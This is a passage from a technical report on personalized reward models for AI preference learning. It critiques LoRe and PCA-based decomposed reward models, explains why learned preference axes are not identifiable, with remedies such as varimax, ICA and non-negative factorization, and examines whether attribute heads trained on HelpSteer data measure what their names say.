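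Unlike PReF, LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This makes the weights easy to read as shares, but it can require more components. For example, if some users like long responses and others like short ones, PReF can represent both groups with a single length component by giving one group a negative weight. LoRe needs one component that rises with length and another that falls with it, and a user who doesn't care about length gets equal weights on the two so that they cancel. LoRe also can't represent an unusually consistent rater by scaling up all their weights, which is the natural way to do so in the Bradley–Terry model.

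Because LoRe computes scores from embeddings, its raters don't have to judge the same pairs. Bose and colleagues could therefore train it on PRISM's real ratings, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average. They report 71.0% accuracy for new users, a figure that others dispute. Because people's prompts overlap so little, LoRe may also treat differences in their prompts as differences in their preferences.

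LoRe did best on simulated users, predicting between 93% and 96% of their choices correctly. When the users varied most, it predicted 93.3% of new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single shared reward. However, the researchers had made each simulated user by combining ten existing reward models, using random non-negative weights that add up to one. LoRe assumes exactly this structure, so the test shows that it can recover the structure when it's there but doesn't show whether real people's preferences have it.

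The team also used comparisons that 40 real workers made between summaries. With 100 comparisons from each worker in the training group, LoRe was 6.2 points more accurate than a shared reward on new workers (66.2% against 60.0%). With 150 comparisons each, its lead fell to 2.4 points, mostly because the shared reward had improved. Part of LoRe's advantage in the smaller sample may therefore have come from using the data more efficiently rather than from capturing real disagreement among workers.

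### Principal components of response differences

Most preference data doesn't record who made each choice. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) introduces Decomposed Reward Models (DRM), a basis built without that information.

They take about 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models, and compute an embedding f for each response. For every comparison they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's:

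z = f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. For a model whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers, PCA returns 2,048 directions. Each direction w_k is a component, and a response's score on it is w_k · f(x, y).

Luo and colleagues point out that any linear reward on the embedding is a weighted sum of these components. The same is true of any complete set of directions at right angles, including random ones. Because the team keeps only 50 components, PCA helps only if its first 50 directions are more useful than others.

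PCA also doesn't determine which end of a direction people prefer, since w and −w have the same spread. The method therefore includes both, making 100 components, and uses a new user's choices to weight them. Each component's weight is proportional to exp(−L), where L is its average error on those choices. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the component assigns to the choices. Suppose a user makes five choices, and the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one on w every time. Before the algorithm scales the weights to add up to one, w gets 0.73 and −w gets 0.27. The two directions are opposite, so their net effect is a weight of 0.46 on w. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same average score on w, w and −w cancel.

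### Does the derivation hold?

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why PCA should find preferences. The check below, which is original to this report and uses only the equations in their paper, suggests that the argument fails because of a sign.

The argument begins by centring the differences, so that the average z is zero. A reward direction w should then maximise

J(w) = average of log σ(w·z) − λ·‖w‖²

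where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w, and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

average of [1 − σ(w·z)]·z = 2λw

For small values of w·z, the paper replaces 1 − σ(w·z) with ½ + c·(w·z), where c is a constant. The ½ drops out because the average z is zero, leaving

c·Σw = 2λw

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, the average of z times its own transpose. The equation requires w to be an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. PCA's directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the amount of stretching, called the eigenvalue, is the spread of the data in that direction. According to the paper, a learned preference approximately lines up with one of PCA's directions under certain conditions.

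The paper never gives a value for c. But 1 − σ(u) falls as u rises, from 0.5 at u = 0 to 0.27 at u = 1, so c must be negative. Its value is −¼, and the equation becomes

Σw = −8λw

This would need a direction with a negative spread, which is impossible. The only solution is w = 0, a reward model that gives every response the same score.

The same result follows without any approximation. Because log σ is concave, the average of log σ(w·z) can't be higher than log σ of the average of w·z. Centring removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the average of w·z is zero for every w, and no direction favours the chosen responses on average. The best achievable value is therefore log ½, which w = 0 reaches without incurring a penalty.

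The paper also considers a version in which w must have length 1, which rules out w = 0. For small values,

log σ(w·z) ≈ −log 2 + (w·z)/2 − (w·z)²/8

Centring makes the middle term average to zero, so the best w is the one with the smallest average of (w·z)². That is the direction of least spread, which PCA returns last.

A second problem is that PCA uses little information about which responses were chosen. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair changes z to −z but leaves z times its own transpose unchanged. Before centring, the matrix that PCA analyses therefore contains no information about the choices. Luo and colleagues used the default settings of a Python library, and scikit-learn's *PCA* function subtracts each feature's mean by default, without rescaling. The matrix is then Σ minus the product of the mean difference and its transpose, so the choices affect the basis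 only through the mean.

Subtracting the mean before running PCA can remove the very attribute that determines the choices, as an extreme example shows. Suppose responses differ only in correctness and length, and four comparisons give the chosen-minus-rejected differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The chosen response is always more correct, and length makes no difference. Subtracting the mean, (1, 0), leaves no variation in correctness, so PCA returns length as the first component, which predicts the choices no better than chance. If the raters had instead picked the longer response in each of the same four pairs, the differences would be (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a mean of (0, 3). PCA would then return correctness, which also predicts these choices no better than chance. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would find the right direction in both cases.

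In real embeddings the mean is probably small compared with the spread in the leading directions, so centring should change little. If so, one could get almost the same basis from pairs of responses that nobody had compared. The team could test this by shuffling which response counts as chosen before running PCA, but they report no such test. Sun and van der Schaar describe the directions as the main axes of variation in human preferences, but it would be more accurate to call them the main axes of variation between responses.

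### How well do the components adapt?

A basis can be useful even if the argument for it fails. People may well care about the ways responses differ most, such as tone or humour. If so, a few dozen PCA directions would be a good place to look for a new user's tastes, and the user's own choices would supply the preference information that the basis lacks.

The most relevant comparison is with 100 random directions, which Luo and colleagues drew from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution and weighted for each "user" in the same way as the PCA components. They also trained an ordinary single-score reward model on the same embeddings and comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly on RewardBench and on RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), a test of preferences that depend on context. Gemma-2B and Llama-3 8B here are reward models, while Gemma-2-9B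 is a chatbot not trained to predict preferences.

| Test and source of embeddings | Single score | Random, uniform | Random, Gaussian | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| RPR, Llama-3 8B | 84.4 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| RPR, Gemma-2-9B | 74.6 | 63.0 | – | 79.6 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3 8B | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
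| RewardBench, Gemma-2-9B | 75.9 | 77.0 | – | 83.0 |

DRM scores highest in every row. But the single-score model had no examples from the user, while DRM and the random directions had five on RPR and 15 on RewardBench. On RPR with Gemma-2B, uniform random directions gain 13.4 points over the single score, and DRM gains 18.6. Most of that improvement therefore comes from adapting to the user at all, and the choice of PCA directions adds about five points.

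The results for Gemma-2-9B are better evidence for PCA. On RPR, the PCA directions beat random ones by 16.6 points. (The paper's text reports this model's gains over the single score as 7.8% and 26%, but those figures match its gains over random directions. The gains over the single score are 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR.) Training a reward model already arranges its embeddings around what people prefer, which may be why even random directions often work well in reward models.

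Luo and colleagues also note that the first PCA direction is the best single component overall on both tests, and that with Gemma-2B it outperforms the trained single score on RewardBench, at 73.5% against 73.3%. They take this as support for their derivation. A simpler explanation is that a reward model's embeddings are likely to vary most along the direction that determines its reward.

The "users" in these tests are subsets of benchmark data, not people. On RPR, each user is the part of the test set about a single attribute, such as humour, scientific rigour or user-friendliness. On RewardBench, each is one of the benchmark's categories, such as safety or reasoning. The comparisons for each user consistently reflect one criterion, so five examples may be enough to identify it. Someone like Ana, who weighs correctness against brevity and sometimes picks the response she likes less, would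 presumably need more. Even for the artificial users, performance was unstable with three examples.

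## Why do learned factors have no unique axes?

For every basis an algorithm could learn, infinitely many others give exactly the same predictions, but their components usually measure different things. Researchers cannot distinguish these bases using recorded choices, however many they collect.

### The same predictions from a different basis

Write a response's K component scores as a list s and a person's weights as a list w, so that the reward is wᵀs, the sum of each weight times its score. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Now replace the scores and weights with

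s′ = Rs and w′ = (R⁻¹)ᵀw

The new reward is

w′ᵀs′ = wᵀR⁻¹Rs = wᵀs

R⁻¹ and R cancel, so each person's reward for every response stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of every choice. This holds for Bradley–Terry and for any other model in which the scores and weights affect the predictions only through the reward.

Ana and Ben's example shows what this does to the components. On correctness and brevity, A minus B was (1, −2). Suppose we replace these components with their sum and their difference (correctness minus brevity). A minus B becomes (−1, 3). Each person's new weights are half the sum and half the difference of their old ones, so Ana's become (1.25, 0.75) and Ben's become (0.75, −0.25). The reward differences stay the same:

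- Ana: 1.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 3 = +1
- Ben: 0.75 × (−1) + (−0.25) × 3 = −1.5

We could even use Ana's own reward as one component and Ben's as the other.

| Components | A minus B | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Reward differences (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, brevity | (1, −2) | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | +1, −1.5 |
| Sum, difference | (−1, 3) | (1.25, 0.75) | (0.75, −0.25) | +1, −1.5 |
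| Ana's reward, Ben's reward | (1, −1.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1, −1.5 |

Each row suggests a different description of the same two people. In the top row, they both like correctness and brevity, in different proportions. In the middle row, they agree about one component and want opposite things from the other. In the bottom row, they seem to have nothing in common. Ben's negative weight in the middle row means only that he cares less about correctness than about brevity, not that he dislikes correctness.

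### What the data still identify

Each person's reward function is the same in every row, apart from the constant, which has no effect in the Bradley–Terry model. The average of everyone's rewards is also the same, as is the space that the components span, meaning the set of all rewards that some choice of weights could produce. With enough data, an analyst can hope to learn all of these, but not single axes or single weights, because R can change them freely.

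Similarity between people's weights also depends on R. It is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between Ana's and Ben's weights is 0.65 in the top two rows and 0 in the bottom one. Sorting users by their learned weights may therefore produce different groups from equally good bases. It would be safer to compare the rewards that people's weights give to the same responses.

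Eldagla and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the cosine similarity between a component and a named concept, such as confidence. They say that a suitable R can give this cosine any value without changing any prediction. That is slightly too strong, because the cosine can't exceed that of the best match anywhere in the learned space. Within that limit the value is arbitrary, so a high cosine for one component is weak evidence that the algorithm has found the concept.

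### Penalties on the weights

One might hope that a penalty on large weights would settle the matter. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, but it can't distinguish between bases that differ by a rotation. A rotation here means an orthogonal matrix Q, one that turns or reflects the axes without stretching them, so that QᵀQ leaves every list unchanged. The new weights are then Qw, and the sum of their squares is

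(Qw)ᵀ(Qw) = wᵀQᵀQw = wᵀw

For example, dividing the sum and difference of correctness and brevity by √2 makes the change of basis orthogonal. Ana's weights change from (2, 0.5) to (1.77, 1.06), but their squares still add up to 4.25.

PReF uses this penalty, which leaves its axes free to rotate. Shenfeld and colleagues point out the ambiguity, and they added the penalty to deal with the scale of the weights. The penalty alone doesn't fix the scale either, because doubling every score and halving every weight keeps the predictions the same and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Something else in training has to stop the scores from growing.

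A penalty on the absolute values of the weights changes when the axes are rotated. Weights of (1, 0) have absolute values that add up to 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71), which add up to 1.41. The penalty is lowest on axes where people put weight on few components, a property called sparsity. This helps if each person cares about only a few things. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to embeddings.

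Ana and Ben both care about both attributes, so they don't fit the assumption. Their absolute weights total 4 on correctness and brevity, and 4.24 on the rotated sum and difference. The rotation with the lowest total, 3.64, has Ana's mixture of four parts correctness to one part brevity as one of its axes. The penalty therefore selects a definite pair of axes, but neither is correctness or brevity.

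### Ordering the axes by variance

PCA orders its directions by variance, which fixes the axes, apart from their signs, as long as no two directions have the same variance.

When two variances are nearly equal, chance decides where the axes go. Suppose two components have variances of 1.1 and 1.0 in a sample, along with a covariance of 0.05 that arose by chance, which would be typical with about 400 observations. The angle θ by which the first axis turns satisfies

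tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (difference in variances) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

so it turns by 22.5 degrees. If another sample has a covariance of −0.05, its first axis turns 22.5 degrees the other way, and the two samples disagree by 45 degrees. With variances of 4 and 1, the same covariance would turn the axis by only about one degree.

PCA can mix attributes even when its axes are stable. Suppose correctness and brevity each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.3 because correct answers tend to be longer. The first component is then their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 1.3, and the second is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 0.7. The middle row of the table shows these components. Any other nonzero correlation would give the same two axes, although a positive one would put the sum first.

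Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that in the factor model they study, the principal components are the true factors after they have been centred, standardised and rotated. PCA therefore finds the right space, but another method has to undo the rotation.

### Rotating towards simple structure

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1930s, when they looked for separate abilities behind people's test scores. Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many zeros as possible in the table of factors, a pattern he called simple structure. Rohe and Zeng quote his surprise that such a plausible idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

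In 1956, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), all rotations fit the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi on the usual conclusion: if we can rotate the factors freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

Analysts kept rotating factors anyway, because the results were often easier to interpret. The most popular method is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. Applied to a table of people's weights, varimax squares the weights on each component, calculates the variance of those squares across people, and adds up the variances. It chooses the rotation that makes this total largest.

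Suppose one person has weights of (1, 0) on two components and another has (0, 1). On each component, one squared weight is 1 and the other is 0, so their variance is 0.25, and the variances for the two components sum to 0.5. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the weights are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Every squared weight is now 0.5, so the sum of the variances is 0. Varimax maximizes this sum, so it picks the original axes, on which each person has a nonzero weight on only one component.

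Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true factors, up to their order and signs, if the factors are independent of each other and leptokurtic, meaning that their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and leptokurtic distributions have heavier tails.

Sparsity is one way to meet this condition. Rohe and Zeng show that any variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. The weight most people share doesn't have to be zero, because adding a constant to everyone's weight doesn't change its kurtosis. For example, it would be enough if more than five-sixths of people put the same weight on humour, while a few loved or hated it. This is more plausible than fewer than one person in six caring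 about each component, which seems wrong for correctness, but it is still an assumption.

PReF's simulated users come close to meeting the conditions. Each cares about two of seven attributes, so if we code their weights as +1, −1 or 0, the kurtosis for each attribute is 3.5. Real people may not meet the conditions as closely. The kurtosis varimax needs also depends on the numbers of people and components. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) studies when varimax fails as the kurtosis approaches the Gaussian value or the number of factors grows.

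Thurstone checked for simple structure by plotting each pair of components. If the structure is simple, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks, and a good rotation lines the streaks up with the axes. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks when they analysed which words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and the varimax rotation aligned them with the axes. Thurstone wrote that a plot whose points are spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", since the points give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another.

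### Looking for independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the role of non-Gaussian factors explicit. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) introduce it in *Independent Component Analysis* with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

ICA assumes that the original signals are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the others. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. ICA therefore looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

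Suppose two independent components each have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 6, an excess of 3 over the Gaussian value. An equal mixture of the two has an excess of (1/√2)⁴ × 3 + (1/√2)⁴ × 3 = 1.5. Turning the axes 45° away from the true components therefore halves the excess, so the true components can be identified by their higher kurtosis.

If both components are Gaussian, the excess is zero in every direction, so it can't identify the axes. Their joint density depends only on x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre, so its contours are circles, which stay the same under any rotation. ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian component. Even when it succeeds, the order, signs and scales of the components remain arbitrary.

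With preferences, one could look for independence in either the scores across responses or the weights across people. The scores are unpromising because most of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity. The weights would be independent only if how much someone values correctness didn't help predict how much they value, for example, citations. If each weight reflects many small influences on a person, the weights may well be close to Gaussian, which is the worst case for ICA.

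Hyvärinen (2013) says in *Independent component analysis* that ICA often works quite well even when the components are far from independent. He is more worried that researchers often report components without checking whether they are reliable.

### Weights that can't be negative

LoRe requires its weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which rules out most rotations and so removes many of the alternative bases. Eldagla and colleagues write that a model loses identifiability without this restriction, which might suggest that LoRe's axes are identified.

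But Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, show that the restriction is never enough without further requirements. Suppose one rater cares only about correctness, c, and another only about brevity, b. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can replace the components with

1.5c − 0.5b and 1.5b − 0.5c

and the weights with (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The first rater's reward is then 0.75 × (1.5c − 0.5b) + 0.25 × (1.5b − 0.5c) = c, as before. The new weights are still non-negative and still add up to one, but each component now rewards one attribute and penalises the other, and both raters appear to have mixed tastes.

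With three components, one can picture each rater's reward as a point inside a triangle whose corners are the components. Any triangle that contains all the points fits equally well, so one needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the smallest. Whether the smallest triangle is the true one depends on how widely the raters are spread.

The simplest condition that guarantees unique axes is separability, which requires that, for each component, at least one rater puts all their weight on it. The condition comes from non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table into two tables without negative entries. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces it to aerial imaging, where some pixels show only one material, such as soil or water, and describes it as relatively restrictive.

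If no rater is at a corner, the smallest shape can be too small. Suppose the most extreme raters in the two-component example have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The method then returns a unique but wrong answer, with 0.8c + 0.2b and 0.2c + 0.8b as the components instead of c and b.

With three or more components, a weaker condition is enough, which Fu and colleagues call "sufficiently scattered". The raters must spread out along every side of the triangle (or its equivalent in more dimensions), but they don't have to reach the corners. Among other things, this requires that each of the K components have at least K − 1 raters who put no weight on it. A correctness component can't meet this requirement if everyone cares at least a little about correctness.

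Vu Thanh and colleagues avoid a smallest-shape rule by also limiting the component scores to a fixed range, such as 1 to 5 for film ratings. The raters must still be spread widely, and many scores must lie at the ends of the range. Their proof also assumes a complete table, but most raters in a preference dataset judge only a tiny share of the responses.

Identifiability can matter a great deal in practice. Fu and colleagues compared two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. The method with no known guarantee of identifiability scattered words about a White House scandal across several topics. The method with a guarantee produced five clean lists of words, including one about the scandal and another about a strike at General Motors. The first method's topics look like mixtures of the second's, though this is only one example and readers have to judge the lists by eye.

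### Anchoring the axes to labelled responses

Labels can also fix the axes. Suppose an algorithm has learned the sum and difference of correctness and brevity, but nobody knows this. If two responses differ only by one point of correctness, their learned scores differ by (1, 1). If they differ only by one point of brevity, their learned scores differ by (1, −1). These two vectors are the columns of R, so applying the inverse of R to the learned scores recovers correctness and brevity.

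In general, K such pairs are enough if their score differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With noisy labels, one would need many more pairs and would fit R by regression. This method requires far fewer labels than rating every response, but it assumes that the labels are right and that each attribute lies in the learned space. If the raters never disagreed about politeness and the algorithm learned only from their disagreements, no change of axes will produce a politeness component.

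### Unique axes may still have no meaning

Some of these remedies make the axes unique only by convention, just as longitude is unique only because everyone measures it from Greenwich. Ordering components by variance, for example, lets two analysts with the same data report the same numbers, but it gives no reason to think that people weigh those components when they choose.

Using varimax, ICA or separability to choose axes means assuming something about how people's preferences arise. If the assumption is true, the axes are the factors that generated the data, but the software will usually return axes even if it is false. This is why Thurstone looked at his plots before interpreting anything.

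Even the true factors may not match any human concept. Suppose raters vary along a single independent factor that makes some of them prefer long, formal, heavily cited answers. Even if an algorithm recovered this factor perfectly, the factor would still combine three qualities that people have separate words for. Statistics alone can't determine whether to call it "formality", "thoroughness" or "academic style".

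### How to compare two training runs

Training the same model twice from different random starting points can give different axes, so comparing component 3 in one run with component 3 in the other is pointless. How the runs should be compared depends on what the method leaves arbitrary.

If only order, sign and scale are arbitrary, as with ICA, one can correlate the two runs' scores on the same responses, pair the components that match best, and flip signs where necessary. Hyvärinen recommends running ICA from many starting points, to check the algorithm, and on resampled or separate data, to check that the components don't depend on the particular sample. A component that keeps reappearing is more likely to be real.

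If any rotation is possible, one should rotate one run to match the other before comparing them. Let S₁ and S₂ be tables of the score differences in the two runs, with one row for each pair of responses. The best rotation Q minimizes the sum of squared differences between S₁ and S₂Q. The singular value decomposition S₂ᵀS₁ = UDVᵀ gives Q = UVᵀ. If any invertible mixing is possible, ordinary linear regression of S₁ on S₂ finds the alignment. In either case, it's best to fit the alignment on some pairs and test it on others.

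Suppose one run returns correctness and brevity, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and another returns their sum and difference. Every component in one run then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every component in the other. If we matched components one to one, we would conclude that the result only partly replicated, but a regression would predict one run's scores perfectly from the other's. Perfect agreement after regression shows only that the runs found the same space, so it can't support a claim that a particular axis is stable.

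The alternative is to skip alignment and compare quantities that R can't change. Eldagla and colleagues did this with data from 941 Community Alignment annotators. They compared the average direction, which is the direction in embedding space that gives the average person's reward. Across ten random starting points, the average cosine between the fitted directions was 0.9999. When they stopped training early, it was 0.82, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign of several distinct solutions.

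They also split the annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each half. The cosine between the two directions fell to 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92. The direction from one half also predicted the other half's choices about as well as that half's own direction did, with 67.0% accuracy compared with 67.2%.

This can happen because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a cosine of 0.38. But if the standard deviation of responses is three times as large along the first dimension as along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.91. Comparing rewards on actual responses is therefore usually more informative than comparing directions. However, the rewards' agreement applies only to responses like those in the comparison. A chatbot trained to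 maximise one of these rewards might produce responses that differ much more along the second dimension, where the two rewards disagree.

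## Do named attributes measure what their names say?

A head labelled "correctness" predicts the scores that annotators gave when asked to rate correctness. Those scores measure correctness only if the annotators could recognise a correct answer and ignored whatever else they liked about the response. Even then, the head measures correctness only if the model learned what the annotators responded to rather than something correlated with it.

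### What the ratings have in common

Only one annotator rated each response in HelpSteer, so agreement between annotators can't be checked. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on each attribute, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows these scores and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, first ratings (HelpSteer2) | Agreement, final data (HelpSteer2) |
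|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Annotators agreed less about verbosity than about correctness, which is surprising because the amount of detail in a response sounds easier to judge than whether it is true. Agreement on coherence was low partly because responses averaged 3.64 out of 4. When almost all scores are high, most matching scores count as chance agreement under this measure.

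Quality control also helped some attributes more than others. Dropping the prompts where annotators disagreed about helpfulness raised agreement on correctness from 0.72 to 0.79, but on complexity only from 0.42 to 0.43.

The correlations suggest that the five attributes contain much less information than five independent attributes would. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525). The other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points, for the total of 73.0% that Wang and colleagues found. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, so it can add almost nothing only if it largely duplicates correctness. That implies a correlation between coherence and correctness of about 0.63 / 0.85 = 0.74, even though a perfectly clear answer can be wrong.

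Some of this overlap is real. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes covering all the relevant facts, so an incomplete answer is both less correct and less helpful. A better language model also tends to write clearer and more accurate answers, so the overlap depends on which responses people rate. HelpSteer2 kept the same attributes but used responses from stronger models. These responses were nearly always coherent, and the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell.

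### The halo effect

Another source of overlap is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a common definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". Someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on every attribute, including ones they barely checked.

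The HelpSteer2 figures are weak evidence of this. If annotators' errors about correctness were unrelated to their errors about helpfulness, noise would limit the correlation between the two sets of scores to about 0.79 for single ratings and 0.92 for averages of three, treating agreement as a measure of reliability. The reported correlation is 0.94, so the errors were probably related.

This doesn't prove a halo effect, because an annotator who misses a false date will also overrate both the correctness and the helpfulness of the answer. In either case, the two scores share the same error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

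Separating a halo effect from real overlap requires changing one attribute while holding the other fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes such a test for language models. The model rates one attribute of an item, first without other information and then with a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. If the rating moves towards the description, the model shows a halo effect.

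### When a language model does the rating

*UltraFeedback* used GPT-4 for all its ratings, so the same halo effect is likely to recur across the whole dataset, and a head trained on those ratings will learn it as part of the attribute. The halo effects of a thousand annotators may partly cancel out because their tastes differ.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) gives an example from 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many ratings, found that correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on a single factor. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style ratings. The stronger models in the sample may really have been better at both, so the correlation can't be attributed entirely to a halo effect. But a head trained on these correctness ratings could predict them quite well by learning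 style.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared language models with human raters. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five skills, along with 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a model's sub-scores that remained after accounting for essay quality and the model's strictness. Models showed a halo when they gave all the sub-scores in one call, and scoring each skill in a separate call halved it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main experiments partly for this reason.

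When Sunkavalli compared language models with trained people on the same scoring scheme, there was no credible evidence that the models' halo was larger. A first comparison had suggested that it was at least as large. The size of the halo alone is therefore not enough to argue against using language models as raters.

The rating models differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Changing a model's version shifted its scores by as much as 133 points. A constant shift cancels out when the same model rates both responses in a pair, but not when a dataset mixes ratings from several versions. Averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

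A model's scores on separate criteria can predict its overall verdict even if they don't measure what the criteria name. If a model copied its overall impression into every criterion, its scores would explain close to 100% of the variance in its verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores explain between 10% and 74% of this variance, depending on the model. A low figure means that the verdict depends on something outside the criteria or is noisy.

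### What correlation does to the weights

Overlap between attributes also makes their weights harder to estimate. If correctness and helpfulness scores rise and fall together, an analyst can't tell from a person's choices which one mattered. The analyst can separate their weights only by using the variation in correctness that helpfulness doesn't predict.

If the correlation is r, that part makes up 1 − r² of the variance in correctness. The variance of the estimated weight therefore grows by a factor of

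1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.9, this is 1 / 0.19 = 5.3, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large. The next table applies the formula to each attribute paired with helpfulness.

| Paired with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Coherence | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Complexity | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Verbosity | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With several attributes, r² is the share of one attribute's variance that the others jointly explain. For helpfulness in HelpSteer, this share is 73.0%, which again gives a factor of 3.7.

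These are rough guides for preference data. The formula is exact for ordinary regression, but it holds only approximately for the Bradley–Terry model when differences in reward are small. For that model, the relevant correlation is also between score differences within pairs, whereas the published correlations are calculated across all responses.

If 100 comparisons were enough to estimate a weight with a standard error of 0.2 when the attributes were uncorrelated, about 900 would be needed when helpfulness and correctness are as correlated as they are in HelpSteer2. Almost all of the difficulty is in estimating how the weight divides between the two attributes. Compared with uncorrelated attributes of equal variance, the variance of the estimated sum of the weights is roughly halved, while the variance of their estimated difference is about 18 times as large. The model can therefore predict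 choices well even when the individual weights are far off.

NVIDIA's reward gives helpfulness a weight of 0.65 and correctness a weight of 0.8. If we swap these two weights and leave out coherence, the new reward correlates at 0.999 with the original on responses like those in HelpSteer2. The original weights therefore don't show that correctness matters more.

Unlike the rotation problem in learned bases, this problem shrinks with more comparisons, as long as no attribute is an exact weighted sum of the others. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty removes each score's correlation with verbosity but not the other correlations between the scores.

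Collecting more comparisons can't correct errors in the ratings. Averaging three coherence ratings with an agreement of 0.43 gives a reliability of about 0.69. If coherence were unrelated to the other attributes, a regression on those averages would underestimate its weight by about 31%. When attributes are correlated, the regression can assign some of that lost weight to an attribute that annotators rated more reliably, such as correctness. Coherence may therefore get a low weight because it was hard to rate, even if people value it.

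### Does a head respond to its own attribute?

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the correctness and verbosity heads of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2. For each maths or code question, GPT-4o wrote one right and one wrong answer, which the team checked against known solutions or with automated tests. GPT-4o then produced a short and a long version of each answer. If both heads are good, the correctness head should score both right answers above both wrong ones, whatever their length, and the verbosity head should separate long answers from short ones, whether or not they are right.

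The correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety, where, for example, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In maths and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Guessing would pick the right answer 50% of the time. The model's overall reward was higher for the right answer 87.5% of the time in safety, but only 59.8% in maths and 59.4% in code.

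When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, the model's accuracy across all domains was 56.1%. This was still the second highest among the 20 models in the main comparison, so training on separate attributes may have somewhat reduced the influence of style.

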